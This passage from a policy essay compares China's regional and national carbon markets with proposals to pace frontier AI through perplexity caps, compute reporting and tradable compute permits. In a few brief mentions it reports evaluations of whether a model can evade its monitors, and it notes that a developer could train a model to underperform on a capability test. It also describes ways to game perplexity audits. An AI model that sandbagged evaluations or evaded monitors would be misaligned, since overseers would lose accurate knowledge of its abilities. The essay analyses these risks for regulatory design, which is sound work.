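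In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. He objected that loss reflects only pretraining, not what a model learns from RL. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

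Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more RL instead, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Kaplan's post also raises the concern that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not confident that it would hold, especially once a cap had pushed companies to find other ways to improve.

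The two companies also measure loss on different code, so their scores can't be compared directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. These problems look fixable, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for every developer.

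Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cheating. A developer could build a very capable model that never produced the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would assign that text zero probability. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but a subtler one might require the auditor to study the training methods and data, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. They still favour a limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, though Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

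Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements. One would score a model's ability after all its training, another would test whether the model can get past the systems that monitor it, and the third would track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The three measurements would give a fuller picture than loss, but a developer could manipulate a test of ability, for instance by training a model to do badly on it.

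Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than some headlines suggest. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and wants other measurements alongside it, while Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool. Kaplan has the stronger argument about using loss alone, and OpenAI's own models are evidence for it. But regulators would still need to measure compute under either proposal. An inspector can estimate a data centre's capacity from its chips and power supply, but measuring a model's loss or abilities requires access to the model, and a regulator first has to know that the model exists.

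### Which Chinese lessons carry over

The Chinese rule that transfers best requires companies to keep evidence as they go. Nobody can retest burned coal, but a developer can save its training logs and intermediate versions of its model, and an inspector can rerun part of the training from them. The regulator would have to specify the required records before training starts, unlike China, which announced its default for untested coal late.

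Default values could also work for compute. A regulator might assume that chips ran at 60% of their maximum speed unless the developer proved otherwise. In the example, this would raise the estimate from 1.8×10^25 to 2.7×10^25 FLOP and give the developer a good reason to keep its logs. However, a developer without logs might be tempted to forge them, as happened with coal.

Verification would be much easier to pay for than in China, which had thousands of emitters to check, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. A government could afford to choose and pay their auditors and send a second team to check the work, as Beijing did. However, the shortage of qualified auditors could be worse than in China, because most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that need auditing.

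Reports of AI compute may not improve as much as Beijing's emissions reports did. Firms there made fewer mistakes after several years of reporting on much the same boilers and meters under much the same rules. AI developers change their training methods from one model to the next, so last year's experience may not help them decide how to count the compute used in a new kind of reinforcement learning.

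Reporting for a threshold also requires less precision than reporting for a carbon market. A Chinese firm gained from every tonne it left out, whereas a developer that has used 5×10^26 FLOP gains nothing by reporting 4×10^26, since both figures are far above the European and Californian thresholds. Only developers near a threshold have much reason to cheat, so auditors could concentrate on them and tolerate fairly large errors elsewhere. If developers had to hold an allowance for every unit of compute, all of them would gain by under-reporting, and the 30% error that the Commission now accepts could be worth a great deal of money.

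## How the pilots created scarcity

The Chinese pilots created demand quickly by making firms hold an allowance for every tonne of verified emissions. They were less successful at creating scarcity, because they gave away nearly all the allowances, let the total grow with the economy and issued extra allowances to some firms that ran badly short.

### Which firms had to take part

Each region set an emissions threshold, and firms above it had to join. ZhongXiang Zhang's *Carbon Emissions Trading in China* (2015) gives the threshold in Shenzhen as 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Hubei included only firms that used at least 60,000 tonnes of coal or the equivalent in other fuels, an amount that releases roughly 120,000 to 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most other regions chose 10,000 or 20,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

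The emissions threshold for including a firm reflected local industry. Zhang and colleagues at MIT and Tsinghua University list 107 firms in Hubei that together emitted 117 million tonnes in 2010, or about 1.1 million each. Shenzhen's 635 firms emitted 32 million tonnes, or about 50,000 each, so a threshold as high as Hubei's would have excluded most of them. A lower threshold covers more emissions but gives the government more firms to check.

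All seven pilots covered heavy industries such as power, steel, cement and chemicals. Beijing's pilot also covered Peking University, Microsoft and the state broadcaster CCTV. By June 2014 the pilots covered 1,919 organisations and 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions. Each pilot covered between 36% (Hubei) and 57% (Shanghai) of its region's emissions.

In June 2014, shortly before the first deadline for handing in allowances, Guangdong let companies apply to leave its pilot if their emissions had fallen below 20,000 tonnes because of maintenance, a suspension of business or bankruptcy. Eighteen companies left and then only had to report their emissions.

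### How governments set the totals

China's plan for 2011 to 2015 gave each region a target for cutting its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP. The targets ranged from 17% in Hubei and Chongqing to 21% in Shenzhen. The pilot governments set their totals to fit these targets and the growth they expected, and the NDRC reviewed the results.

Suppose a region emitted 100 million tonnes in 2010, expects its economy to grow by 50% by 2015, and must cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 19%. If emissions grew as fast as the economy, they would reach 150 million tonnes. The target allows 81% of that, or 121.5 million tonnes, so the region can meet it while emitting over a fifth more than in 2010.

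A total calculated this way is only as accurate as the growth forecast. If the economy grew by 30% instead, the target would allow 105.3 million tonnes. A government that had planned for 121.5 million would have allowed about 15% too much, and firms would have little reason to buy allowances from one another.

Regions could also choose how strict to be. In *Lessons Learned from China's Regional Carbon Market Pilots*, Zhang, Wang and Du call the lack of a national design the pilots' fundamental flaw. They argue that without a national climate law, local governments are less likely to take the problem seriously.

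### Who got free allowances, and how many

Most pilots based an existing firm's allowances on its average emissions from about 2009 to 2012, or on its past emissions per unit of output. They used benchmarks for some industries and for new firms.

Chinese writers call grandfathering's bias against firms that cut their emissions early "whipping the fast ox". Chongqing addressed it by using each firm's highest annual emissions between 2008 and 2012 as the baseline. Suppose a firm emitted 120,000 tonnes in 2008 and cut that by 10,000 tonnes a year, to 80,000 in 2012. A baseline using its 2009 to 2012 average would be 95,000 tonnes, but Chongqing's would be 120,000. This would avoid penalising the firm for its early cuts, but before any reduction factor it would give the firm 40,000 more allowances than it needed to cover emissions at the 2012 level.

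Shanghai gave firms extra allowances for energy-saving projects they had carried out between 2006 and 2011. The bonus was 30% of the emissions each project had avoided.

Shenzhen had hundreds of manufacturers whose future output was hard to predict, so it made them compete for allowances. The city fixed the total allowances for each industry and told the firms the industry's past and target emissions per unit. Each firm then forecast its output and asked for allowances. The firm could accept the city's offer and leave, or hold out for a better one in the next round. Every firm that accepted left fewer allowances for the others, and firms still holding out in the last round had to take what remained. A firm that exaggerated its needs therefore risked ending up with less.

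The pilots could also adjust allowances later. Where a firm's allocation depended on its output, they corrected it once they knew the actual figure. Hubei also capped the shortfall a firm had to cover. If a firm's emissions exceeded its allowances by more than 20%, or by more than 200,000 tonnes, the province covered the amount above that limit from a reserve. A firm with 600,000 allowances that emitted 800,000 tonnes would have to find 120,000 more, and the reserve would supply the other 80,000. The rule protected firms whose emissions grew suddenly, but the firms with the largest shortfalls did not have to buy all the allowances they lacked.

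### Why Guangdong made firms buy 3%

Guangdong was the only pilot that made firms buy some of their initial allowances. In the first year, a firm had to buy 3% of its allocation at auction before it could receive the other 97% free. The province wanted firms to feel the cost of emissions directly. The share they had to buy was due to rise to 10% in 2015.

The province would not accept less than 60 yuan per allowance. A firm with an allocation of a million tonnes therefore had to spend at least 1.8 million yuan on 30,000 allowances to receive the other 970,000 free. Even so, only 178 of 242 companies had bought their share after six auctions. The other 64 could not use their free allowances or trade. One company objected that firms elsewhere in China did not have to pay.

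The price was also a poor measure of what an allowance was worth. Firms that traded with one another in the first year paid about 55 yuan on average, less than the province's minimum price. They traded 1.19 million tonnes, while the province sold about 11 million. Most of the apparent demand in Guangdong thus came from compulsory purchases from the government.

For the pilot's second year, Guangdong cut the minimum price to 25 yuan, raised it to 40 over four auctions, and gave firms more choice over when and where to buy.

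### What happens when output grows

Under an intensity limit, a firm can be short of allowances and still increase its emissions. Suppose the benchmark for power stations is 0.80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh). An older plant emits 0.85 tonnes per MWh and a newer one emits 0.75, and each produces 10 million MWh a year. Both then raise their output by 20%.

| | Output (million MWh) | Allowances (million) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Balance (million) |
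|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older plant, before | 10 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 short |
| Newer plant, before | 10 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 spare |
| Older plant, after | 12 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 0.6 short |
| Newer plant, after | 12 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 spare |

In both years the older plant can buy the allowances it lacks from the newer one, so both comply, but their combined emissions rise from 16 million to 19.2 million tonnes.

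The older plant still has a good reason to become more efficient. If allowances cost 50 yuan each, it pays 30 million yuan for the 0.6 million allowances it lacks after the expansion. It could avoid that bill by reducing its emissions to 0.80 tonnes per MWh.

But it has little reason to produce less. Each extra MWh adds 0.85 tonnes of emissions and brings 0.80 free allowances, so the plant has to buy only 0.05 more, for 2.50 yuan. Under an absolute cap it would need all 0.85, at a cost of 42.50 yuan. The newer plant earns 2.50 yuan for each extra MWh, because it gets 0.80 allowances and needs only 0.75. An intensity limit rewards cleaner production and does little to discourage growth, which probably suited a government that wanted both.

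### Trading before the deadline

By 1 December 2014, firms and investors had traded 14.4 million tonnes in the seven pilots for 536 million yuan, an average of about 37 yuan a tonne. Hubei accounted for roughly half the volume.

Prices varied widely because each pilot was a separate market. In November 2013 an allowance cost about 27 yuan in Shanghai, 50 in Beijing and 80 in Shenzhen. Shenzhen's price had been 28 to 30 yuan when trading began in June. Firms in Shenzhen could not buy the cheaper allowances from firms in Shanghai, so the country lost part of the benefit of trading.

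Many firms waited to trade until the deadline for handing in their allowances was near. In Beijing, 75% of trading between the market's opening and the first deadline took place in the final month, compared with 65% in Shanghai and 73% in Shenzhen. Beijing's price rose by 24% in a week, to 66.48 yuan, as firms rushed to buy.

Zhang gives several reasons for the delay. Some firms doubted that the government would enforce the rules, and others did not understand how to trade. Firms were also unsure how long their allowances would remain valid, so they bought only what they needed to comply. Those that waited often paid more than they would have earlier in the year.

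Shanghai used an auction to encourage firms to trade earlier. Two weeks before its deadline, the city announced that it would auction 580,000 allowances on the last day to firms that were still short. It set the minimum bid at 1.2 times the recent market price, and no lower than 46 yuan, so that firms would not gain by waiting. Firms traded 584,000 tonnes in those two weeks, 37% of the total since the market opened. Only two firms needed the auction, and they bought 7,220 allowances.

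### Signs of too many allowances

The small volume of trade suggests that the pilots may have issued too many allowances. The 14.4 million tonnes traded by December 2014 was about 1.2% of the 1.2 billion tonnes that the pilots covered. Low trade doesn't prove there was a surplus, since a firm with exactly the allowances it needs has no reason to trade, and a firm with spare ones may keep them.

Prices are better evidence of scarcity. If allowances had been scarce enough to force firms into expensive cuts, prices should have risen towards the cost of those cuts. Zhang, Wang and Du found that prices rose at first in most pilots and then gradually declined. Zhang and colleagues had judged early on that prices were too low to produce the cuts the national carbon-intensity target required.

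Air pollution rules, as well as generous allocation, may have led to a surplus of allowances. Zhang, Wang and Du point out that China's air pollution rules were stricter than its carbon rules and forced firms to burn less coal. These firms then needed fewer allowances, which pushed the price down. A pilot could therefore issue the number of allowances it had planned and still end up with too many.

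The rules on saving allowances made matters worse, because firms could carry spare allowances from one year to the next only until the pilots' scheduled end in 2015. When allowances are about to expire, owners have reason to sell any they don't need, and buyers have no reason to buy more than they need that year. A surplus in the last year could therefore drive the price close to zero, as it had in Europe in 2007. Letting firms keep their allowances reduces a surplus's effect on today's price, but the surplus then makes later limits easier to meet.

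Some governments prepared to support the price. Beijing planned to buy allowances if the average price fell below 20 yuan for ten trading days, and to auction more if it rose above 150. Shenzhen could buy back up to 10% of a year's allowances. Such purchases can prevent a collapse, but the government has to pay to remove the excess allowances it issued.

Surplus allowances from earlier years have been a lasting problem in Guangdong. The province recently reduced the share of allowances it gives out for free and revised its rules on leftover ones (周, 2026, *2025年碳配额成交量创新高，全国碳市场扩容提速*).

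### How credits found buyers

Chinese firms had little use for credits until the pilots accepted them in place of some allowances. The limit was 5% in Beijing and Shanghai, 8% in Chongqing and 10% in the other four regions.

On 28 November 2013, the day Beijing's pilot opened, the city's exchange handled the first sale of credits under the NDRC's 2012 rules. The buyer took 10,000 tonnes at 16 yuan each, more than Tianping bought in the exchange's first carbon sale four years earlier.

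Firms wanted credits because they were cheaper than allowances, which cost about 50 yuan each in Beijing at the time. For example, a firm that owed 100,000 allowances and had only 95,000 could buy the missing 5,000 for 250,000 yuan, or hand in 5,000 credits that cost 80,000 yuan. Even a firm with enough allowances could profit by handing in credits and selling the allowances it no longer needed.

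Potential demand was very large by the standards of the voluntary exchanges. If every firm in the pilots had used as many credits as the rules allowed, they would have needed between 60 million and 120 million a year.

Some regions reserved part of this demand for local projects. Hubei accepted only credits from within the province, and Guangdong required at least 70% to be local. These rules helped local sellers but limited the supply of cheap credits available to firms, which supported the price of allowances.

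In the national market, credits now cost about as much as allowances. In October 2026 the average credit sold for 95.97 yuan and the average allowance for 94.75, according to the Yicai Research Institute's monthly market report, *第一财经研究院碳市场月报* (2026). A buyer pays for a credit largely because it can replace an allowance, so a rise in the price of one tends to pull up the other. Credits can also pull allowance prices down. The Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics's *2025年全国碳市场交易数据分析及各季度运行报告* (2026) partly attributes a fall in allowance prices in March 2025 to the first credits from China's relaunched voluntary market.

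### How strict the national market is

The national market has kept the pilots' most generous features. In September 2026 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment issued its allocation plan, which covers power stations for 2025 and 2026 and steel, cement and aluminium producers for 2026. Xinhua reports that all four industries will still get their allowances free, under intensity limits.

The three industries that joined in 2025 did not have to cut emissions or buy allowances for their first year, because the ministry's work plan for the expansion set each firm's 2024 allowances equal to its verified emissions. The main aim was to teach firms the rules and improve their data. For 2025 and 2026, cleaner producers get more allowances than they need and dirtier ones get fewer, but each industry's total allowances should roughly match its emissions. Producers can therefore gain or lose money through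 trade without their industry having to cut its total emissions. The ministry plans to tighten the limits gradually from 2027.

Power stations face slightly more pressure. Sxcoal's *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* reports that the July draft of the plan cut their benchmark by 0.35% for 2025 and by another 0.35% for 2026. The final plan also lowered the benchmarks. The draft's first cut would remove 28,000 allowances from the older plant in the example, if it produced 10 million MWh. Replacing them at 95 yuan each would cost about 2.7 million yuan, compared with 47.5 million for the half a million allowances the plant already lacks.

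The final plan also ended a policy that had let firms carry spare allowances into later years. The Yicai Research Institute expects this to help raise the price by restricting supply. But the price could fall at first, since firms that have hoarded allowances may sell them before they lose their value. The plan also cut the share of allowances that firms receive in advance to 50%, which leaves them with fewer to sell early in the year.

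The market has grown far larger than the pilots ever were. Xinhua puts trade in 2025 at a record 235 million tonnes, worth 14.63 billion yuan. That volume was less than 3% of the emissions the market now covers. Petrochemicals, chemicals, paper and aviation are likely to join next, as officials have begun preparing to include them.

The pilots continue alongside the national market and cover some industries that it does not. Hubei's pilot now includes data centres, so some Chinese computing already falls under a carbon market, though the regulated unit is tonnes of carbon dioxide rather than FLOP.

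Firms in the national market still tend to wait until near the year-end deadline to trade. They traded only 6.5 million tonnes in the whole first quarter of 2025, but about 3.1 million tonnes a day in October 2026, more than twice the September rate. This habit may be changing slowly. According to 周, 68% more large emitters traded on an average day in 2025 than in 2024.

### Prices in 2026

The national price has swung widely. Allowances started 2025 at 97 yuan, but that year's trades averaged only about 62. DICP's *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026) reports that the price rose from 74.63 yuan in early January 2026 to 79.54 at the end of March. DICP partly attributes the rise to firms in the three new industries buying early, because 2026 was the first year they could face a real shortage. In July the price rose 18%, as the government published plans to extend and tighten the market.

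In October 2026 allowances sold for 94.50 to 99.80 yuan. The pilots' prices still varied widely, averaging about 100 yuan in Beijing, 57 in Shanghai, 45 in Shenzhen, and between 31 and 39 in Tianjin, Hubei, Guangdong and Chongqing.

Much of the rise in the national price followed announcements about future rules, so traders could be paying for scarcity that the government has promised but not yet created. The high price therefore doesn't prove that the current limit is strict.

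### The planned move to absolute caps

China's leaders have promised to replace the intensity limits with absolute caps in stages. *Opinions on Advancing the Green and Low-Carbon Transition* (2025), a policy document from the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council, calls for absolute caps by 2027 in industries whose emissions are relatively stable. It calls for the whole market to use absolute caps by 2030, with firms paying for some of their allowances.

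Until then, the official goal is modest. The government's July 2026 plans spread the 3% cut in emissions per unit of product over the five years to 2030. If output grows by 3.1% in that time, total emissions will return to their starting level.

An absolute cap would be much harder on growing industries. In the power station example, the two plants raised their combined output from 20 million to 24 million MWh. If the government had kept their allowances at 16 million, they would have had to cut their average emissions from 0.80 tonnes per MWh to 0.67, or produce less.

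Industries with stable emissions are the easiest to start with because a cap near their current emissions requires little change, though it may therefore achieve little at first. If output then falls, an industry could have spare allowances without having become any cleaner, much as a pilot could if its economy grew more slowly than expected.

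## Tradable compute allowances

Two proposals from early 2026 would ration AI compute with tradable allowances. Christoph wants to make frontier training safer, while Bornstein and Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies. Carbon trading suits the energy goal better, because a unit of electricity does similar harm whoever uses it, whereas one huge training run may be far more dangerous than many small ones. However, Bornstein and Bedi's formula for allocating allowances would undo much of their scheme's effect.

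### Christoph's permits for large training runs

Christoph's February 2026 proposal covers only training runs that a regulator considers high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of the model's likely capabilities. The regulator would cap the total compute for such runs in a given period, and developers would obtain tradable permits measured in units of compute. Some of the revenue from auctions would pay for auditors and safety testing in countries that lack them.

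Independent evaluators also assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings determine a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no figures, so suppose two developers each want to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and permits cost $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. The first has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it pays $80 million. The second has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $150 million. The second developer could save $70 million by matching the first's safeguards.

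Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. The regulator would not need to watch every run as it happened, as long as evasion cost more than compliance.

The multiplier loosens the cap on total compute. If the regulator issues permits for 10^27 FLOP and every developer has a multiplier of 1, developers can use 10^27 FLOP in total. If they all improve their safeguards and earn a multiplier of 0.5, the same permits cover 2×10^27 FLOP. The regulator could issue fewer permits as scores improved, but developers as a group would then gain less from improving safeguards.

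### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for inference

In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi proposed limiting the power that companies use for inference, which earns most of the revenue and causes a large share of AI's emissions. They would exempt training because they think a cap on all compute would be unrealistic and would hurt research.

Every company above a certain amount of compute would have to take part. It would receive free allowances each year, which it could use, sell or save, and would pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. The formula is A = O × B × C:

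- A is the number of allowances a company receives.
- O is its output, which they measure as the FLOP it uses. A regulator could average this over two years, as the European carbon market does.
- B is the benchmark, the power a company should need per FLOP.
- C is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could raise it to reward clean electricity or discourage relocation, and lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

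A company that needs less power per FLOP than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances to one that needs more. Bornstein and Bedi call this cap-and-trade, but their formula, much like China's intensity rule, doesn't cap the total. They expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient, but total energy use would still rise if compute grew faster than the benchmark fell.

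Counting FLOP as output also fails to reward some of the best ways to save energy. Bornstein and Bedi's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that, with limited access to advanced chips, found ways to get good results from less computation. Under their formula, a company that halved the FLOP behind each answer would also halve its output and eventually lose half its allowances. It would pay less for electricity but have no extra allowances to sell. The regulator could count answers instead, but then a one-line greeting would count as much as a long mathematical proof.

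The scheme would probably not earn small companies much either, because their allowances depend on how much compute they use. Bornstein and Bedi cite figures of up to 0.34 watt-hours of electricity per query. At 0.34 watt-hours, a start-up that answered 3.4 million queries a day would use about 420,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If it needed 10% less energy than the benchmark, it could sell allowances for about 47,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the price of the electricity itself, they would bring in less than $5,000 a year.

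### The model of a company's choice

Bornstein and Bedi use a simple model to argue that their scheme reduces compute. A company chooses how much compute, x, to use. More compute lowers its model's loss, which they write as 1/x^k, where k determines how quickly the loss falls. Each unit of compute costs a. The company therefore maximises

u = −1/x^k − ax

It should keep adding compute until the last unit reduces the loss by exactly as much as it costs. That gives

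x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses 10 units.

Now suppose the company receives F allowances, each good for one unit of compute, and can trade them at a price b. If it uses x units, it has F − x left to sell, or must buy the difference if that number is negative. Its payoff becomes

u = −1/x^k − ax + b(F − x)

Each unit of compute now costs a + b, because the company gives up an allowance it could have sold. The best choice is

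x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With an allowance price of 0.03, the company uses 5 units, half as much as before.

In this result, the number of free allowances a company receives does not affect how many units it uses. A company with 10 allowances and a company with 2 both use 5 units, but the first sells 5 allowances and the second buys 3. A government can therefore give allowances away without weakening the incentive to cut, as long as the number a company receives does not depend on its later behavior.

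Bornstein and Bedi assume that allowances have a positive price, but the price depends on how many the government issues. The table applies their formula to a group of identical companies, a calculation that is not in their paper. The price settles at the level where the companies want to use exactly the allowances they have.

| Allowances per company | Price of an allowance | Compute each company uses |
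|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0525 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 |

If each company has 10 or more allowances, none has a reason to buy more, and they all use as much compute as they did before the scheme. The theorem therefore shows that companies cut back if allowances are scarce, but not that a government will make them scarce, which the governments running the Chinese pilots found difficult.

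The allowance price also has to be high. At 0.03, an allowance costs three times as much as the compute. If it cost only a tenth as much as the compute, the company would use about 9.5 units instead of 10.

Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company can be better off under the scheme if it gets enough allowances, which in the example means more than about 6.7. But if the companies are alike and the price is 0.03, they can receive only 5 each on average. Some can gain from selling allowances, but the companies as a group lose.

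### When using compute earns allowances

The model treats a company's allowances as fixed, but the formula A = O × B × C gives a company more allowances when it uses more compute. A further calculation of the same kind, which Bornstein and Bedi also do not make, shows that this changes the result a great deal.

A company that needs about 11% more energy per FLOP than the benchmark would receive 0.9 allowances for each unit of compute it uses. It must give up one allowance per unit, so the effective allowance price is a tenth of 0.03, or 0.003. With k at 1 and a at 0.01, the company uses the square root of 1/0.013, or about 8.8 units. The scheme cuts its use by 12% instead of by half.

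A company that beat the benchmark could have a reason to use more compute. If each unit earned it 1.1 allowances, it would make 0.003 on every unit and use about 12 units, compared with 10 without the scheme.

These figures assume that the allowance price stays at 0.03 and that the company gets its new allowances at once. With a two-year average, it would have to wait, which would weaken the effect somewhat. Both companies would still have a good reason to use less energy per FLOP, and work might move from inefficient data centres to efficient ones. So the scheme could make computing cleaner, but the claim that it "provably" reduces the amount of computing depends on leaving out the allocation formula.

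A regulator could avoid the problem by grandfathering allowances and never updating the baseline. But that would favour companies that were already large, the opposite of what Bornstein and Bedi want.

### Whether one FLOP does as much harm as another

Bornstein and Bedi can argue that energy use, like carbon dioxide, does the same harm whoever is responsible for it. If two data centres each draw a kilowatt-hour from the same grid, they cause about the same emissions.

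In that case, however, a government could include data centres in a carbon market, as Hubei has done. A carbon market would also account for the source of the electricity. Bornstein and Bedi criticise a proposed tax on data centres' electricity because it would treat clean and dirty power alike, but their benchmark does the same unless the regulator corrects it with the assistance factor.

The comparison with carbon is much weaker for the risks that concern Christoph, because a cap on the industry's total compute would not stop one developer from using all of it in a single training run. Suppose the cap on large runs is 10^27 FLOP a year. A hundred developers could each train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or one developer could buy all the permits and train a single model with 10^27. The hundred smaller models would probably resemble models that already exist, while the large one might have abilities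 that nobody has seen before. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the compute used to train a model as a guide to its risk.

Environmental regulators have a similar problem with toxic pollutants that settle near their source, because a factory can buy enough permits to comply with a national cap and still poison the town next to it.

Some risks also depend little on the size of any one training run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should often focus on everything a developer does, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. It suggests that such rules could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute.

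Christoph could answer part of this objection by changing how many permits a run needs. For example, a developer might need one permit per unit of compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP but three per unit for a run of 10^27. The regulator could also forbid any run above a certain size, however many permits the developer held. Either rule would make very large runs rarer, but both require the regulator to decide how dangerous a run of each size is, which a carbon regulator doesn't have to do for emissions.

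### Who would end up with the permits

Trading moves permits to the companies that will pay the most for them. Christoph sees this as an advantage because scarce compute would go to the "highest-value uses". But a use that is valuable to a company may not be valuable or safe for anyone else, and only a few companies could afford to compete.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. The $150 million permit bill in the earlier example would be about 0.02% of either total. Companies with that much money would probably buy the permits before they put much effort into reducing their multipliers.

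A cap would also give developers a new reason to buy more compute than they need. Suppose three developers have 10 permits each. If one buys four from each of the others, it has 18 and they have 6 each, so it can train a model with three times as much compute as either of them. Its competitors could respond by renting more chips if there were no cap, but under a cap, every permit it buys is one they can't use. A steelworks gains much less from hoarding carbon allowances, because most of the other firms in China's national market are not its competitors.

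Developers might also hardly trade at all. A power station loses nothing by selling permits that help a cement works stay open, but OpenAI might refuse to sell Anthropic the permits for its next model at any realistic price. Even asking to buy permits would reveal something about a company's plans. If nobody traded, each company would keep the permits it was first given, and the regulator would in effect have chosen the leading AI company.

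The usual remedies are to limit the share of permits that one company can hold and to make unused permits expire. A limit of 40% would prevent the developer in the example from holding more than 12 of the 30 permits. These rules seem worth having, but each blocks some trades, and the case for a permit market depends on letting companies trade.

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme is less vulnerable to hoarding because a company can cut its inference a little without losing its place at the frontier, and because many more companies run models than train the largest ones.

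### Putting a number on safety

Christoph argues that regulating compute avoids the subjective judgements needed to regulate what models can do, but the risk multiplier reintroduces them. In the earlier example, $70 million depended on the evaluators' opinion of two developers' safeguards.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a related proposal in which several outside assessors, each with an employee's access, estimate the risk that a company's operations create, and the government sets a maximum. The paper considers this the best form of regulation if a government could do it well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down.

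But they expect companies to put pressure on the assessors. A hostile government could also use the scores to punish a company it disliked, and an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. They contrast this with a rule that companies must use, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Such a rule applies equally to every frontier company, and a breach is less ambiguous.

Christoph accepts that a permit system would have to deal with manipulation and points out that bank regulators already do. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, just as developers would need more permits for riskier models. But before the 2008 financial crisis, such rules let banks hold very little capital against mortgage securities with high credit ratings, many of which turned out to be risky.

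A permit scheme without a multiplier might do even less for safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a model in which developers divide their spending between safety, which reduces the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. If compute became more expensive, a developer might buy less of it, or it might cut its safety budget to keep up. The multiplier at least gives it a direct financial reason to protect that budget.

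A few broad grades would probably work better than a precise score. For instance, the regulator could set a lower multiplier for any developer that had passed an outside security audit. Companies would still argue over who had passed, but an assessor could not change a developer's bill by millions of dollars through a small adjustment to its score.

### Whether to fix the price or the quantity

A tax would fix the price of compute, while a cap would fix the quantity. If the government knew exactly how much companies valued compute, it could get the same result either way. *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes* (2025) proves a similar result for carbon, showing that under certain conditions, a tax and a permit market with the same target for expected emissions leave each company equally well off.

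The choice between setting a price and limiting the quantity matters when the government is uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the standard comparison in 1974, and recent work such as *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) builds on it. In the simplest case, a price works better if the value of an extra unit to companies changes faster with the quantity than the harm from that unit does, and a quantity limit works better if the reverse is true.

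Suppose the government expects the first unit of compute to be worth $100 million to developers, with each further unit worth $1 million less. Every unit does $40 million of harm. The government wants developers to stop when the next unit is worth only $40 million, which happens after 60 units. It can aim for this with either a tax of $40 million per unit or a cap of 60 units.

Demand then turns out to be higher than the government expected, with every unit worth $20 million more. The best amount is now 80 units, which developers use under the tax. Under the cap, they stop at 60, and society loses about $200 million in net benefits.

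Now suppose the harm jumps to $500 million per unit after the 60th, perhaps because models beyond that point can do something very dangerous. The best amount is still 60 units, which is what the cap allows. With the tax, developers use 80. They gain $1 billion from the extra 20 units, but those units cause $10 billion of harm.

Carbon dioxide is closer to the first case over a single year. The damage depends mainly on what has built up over decades, so a few million tonnes more or less this year hardly changes the harm from the next tonne. Much the same is true of energy use in data centres. Weitzman's comparison is therefore a reason for Bornstein and Bedi to prefer a tax to their tradable allowances.

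Frontier training may be closer to the second case, which supports a limit on quantity. But the danger would come from the compute used to train a single model, while Christoph's permits limit the total across all large runs. If models became dangerous above 10^27 FLOP, the obvious response would be to forbid larger runs, but a tradable cap would let a developer do one by buying enough permits.

Nobody knows whether such a jump exists or where it would be. If a government thinks it could be almost anywhere, the expected harm rises more smoothly and the case for a strict limit weakens. That case becomes stronger again if the worst outcome is an irreversible disaster.

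A regulator should be careful about copying Beijing's plan to auction more allowances if the price rose too high. This protects firms in a carbon market from sudden costs, though it allows some extra emissions. In a market for frontier training runs, it would let a rich developer exceed the limit when it most wanted to.

### Fixed ceilings without trading

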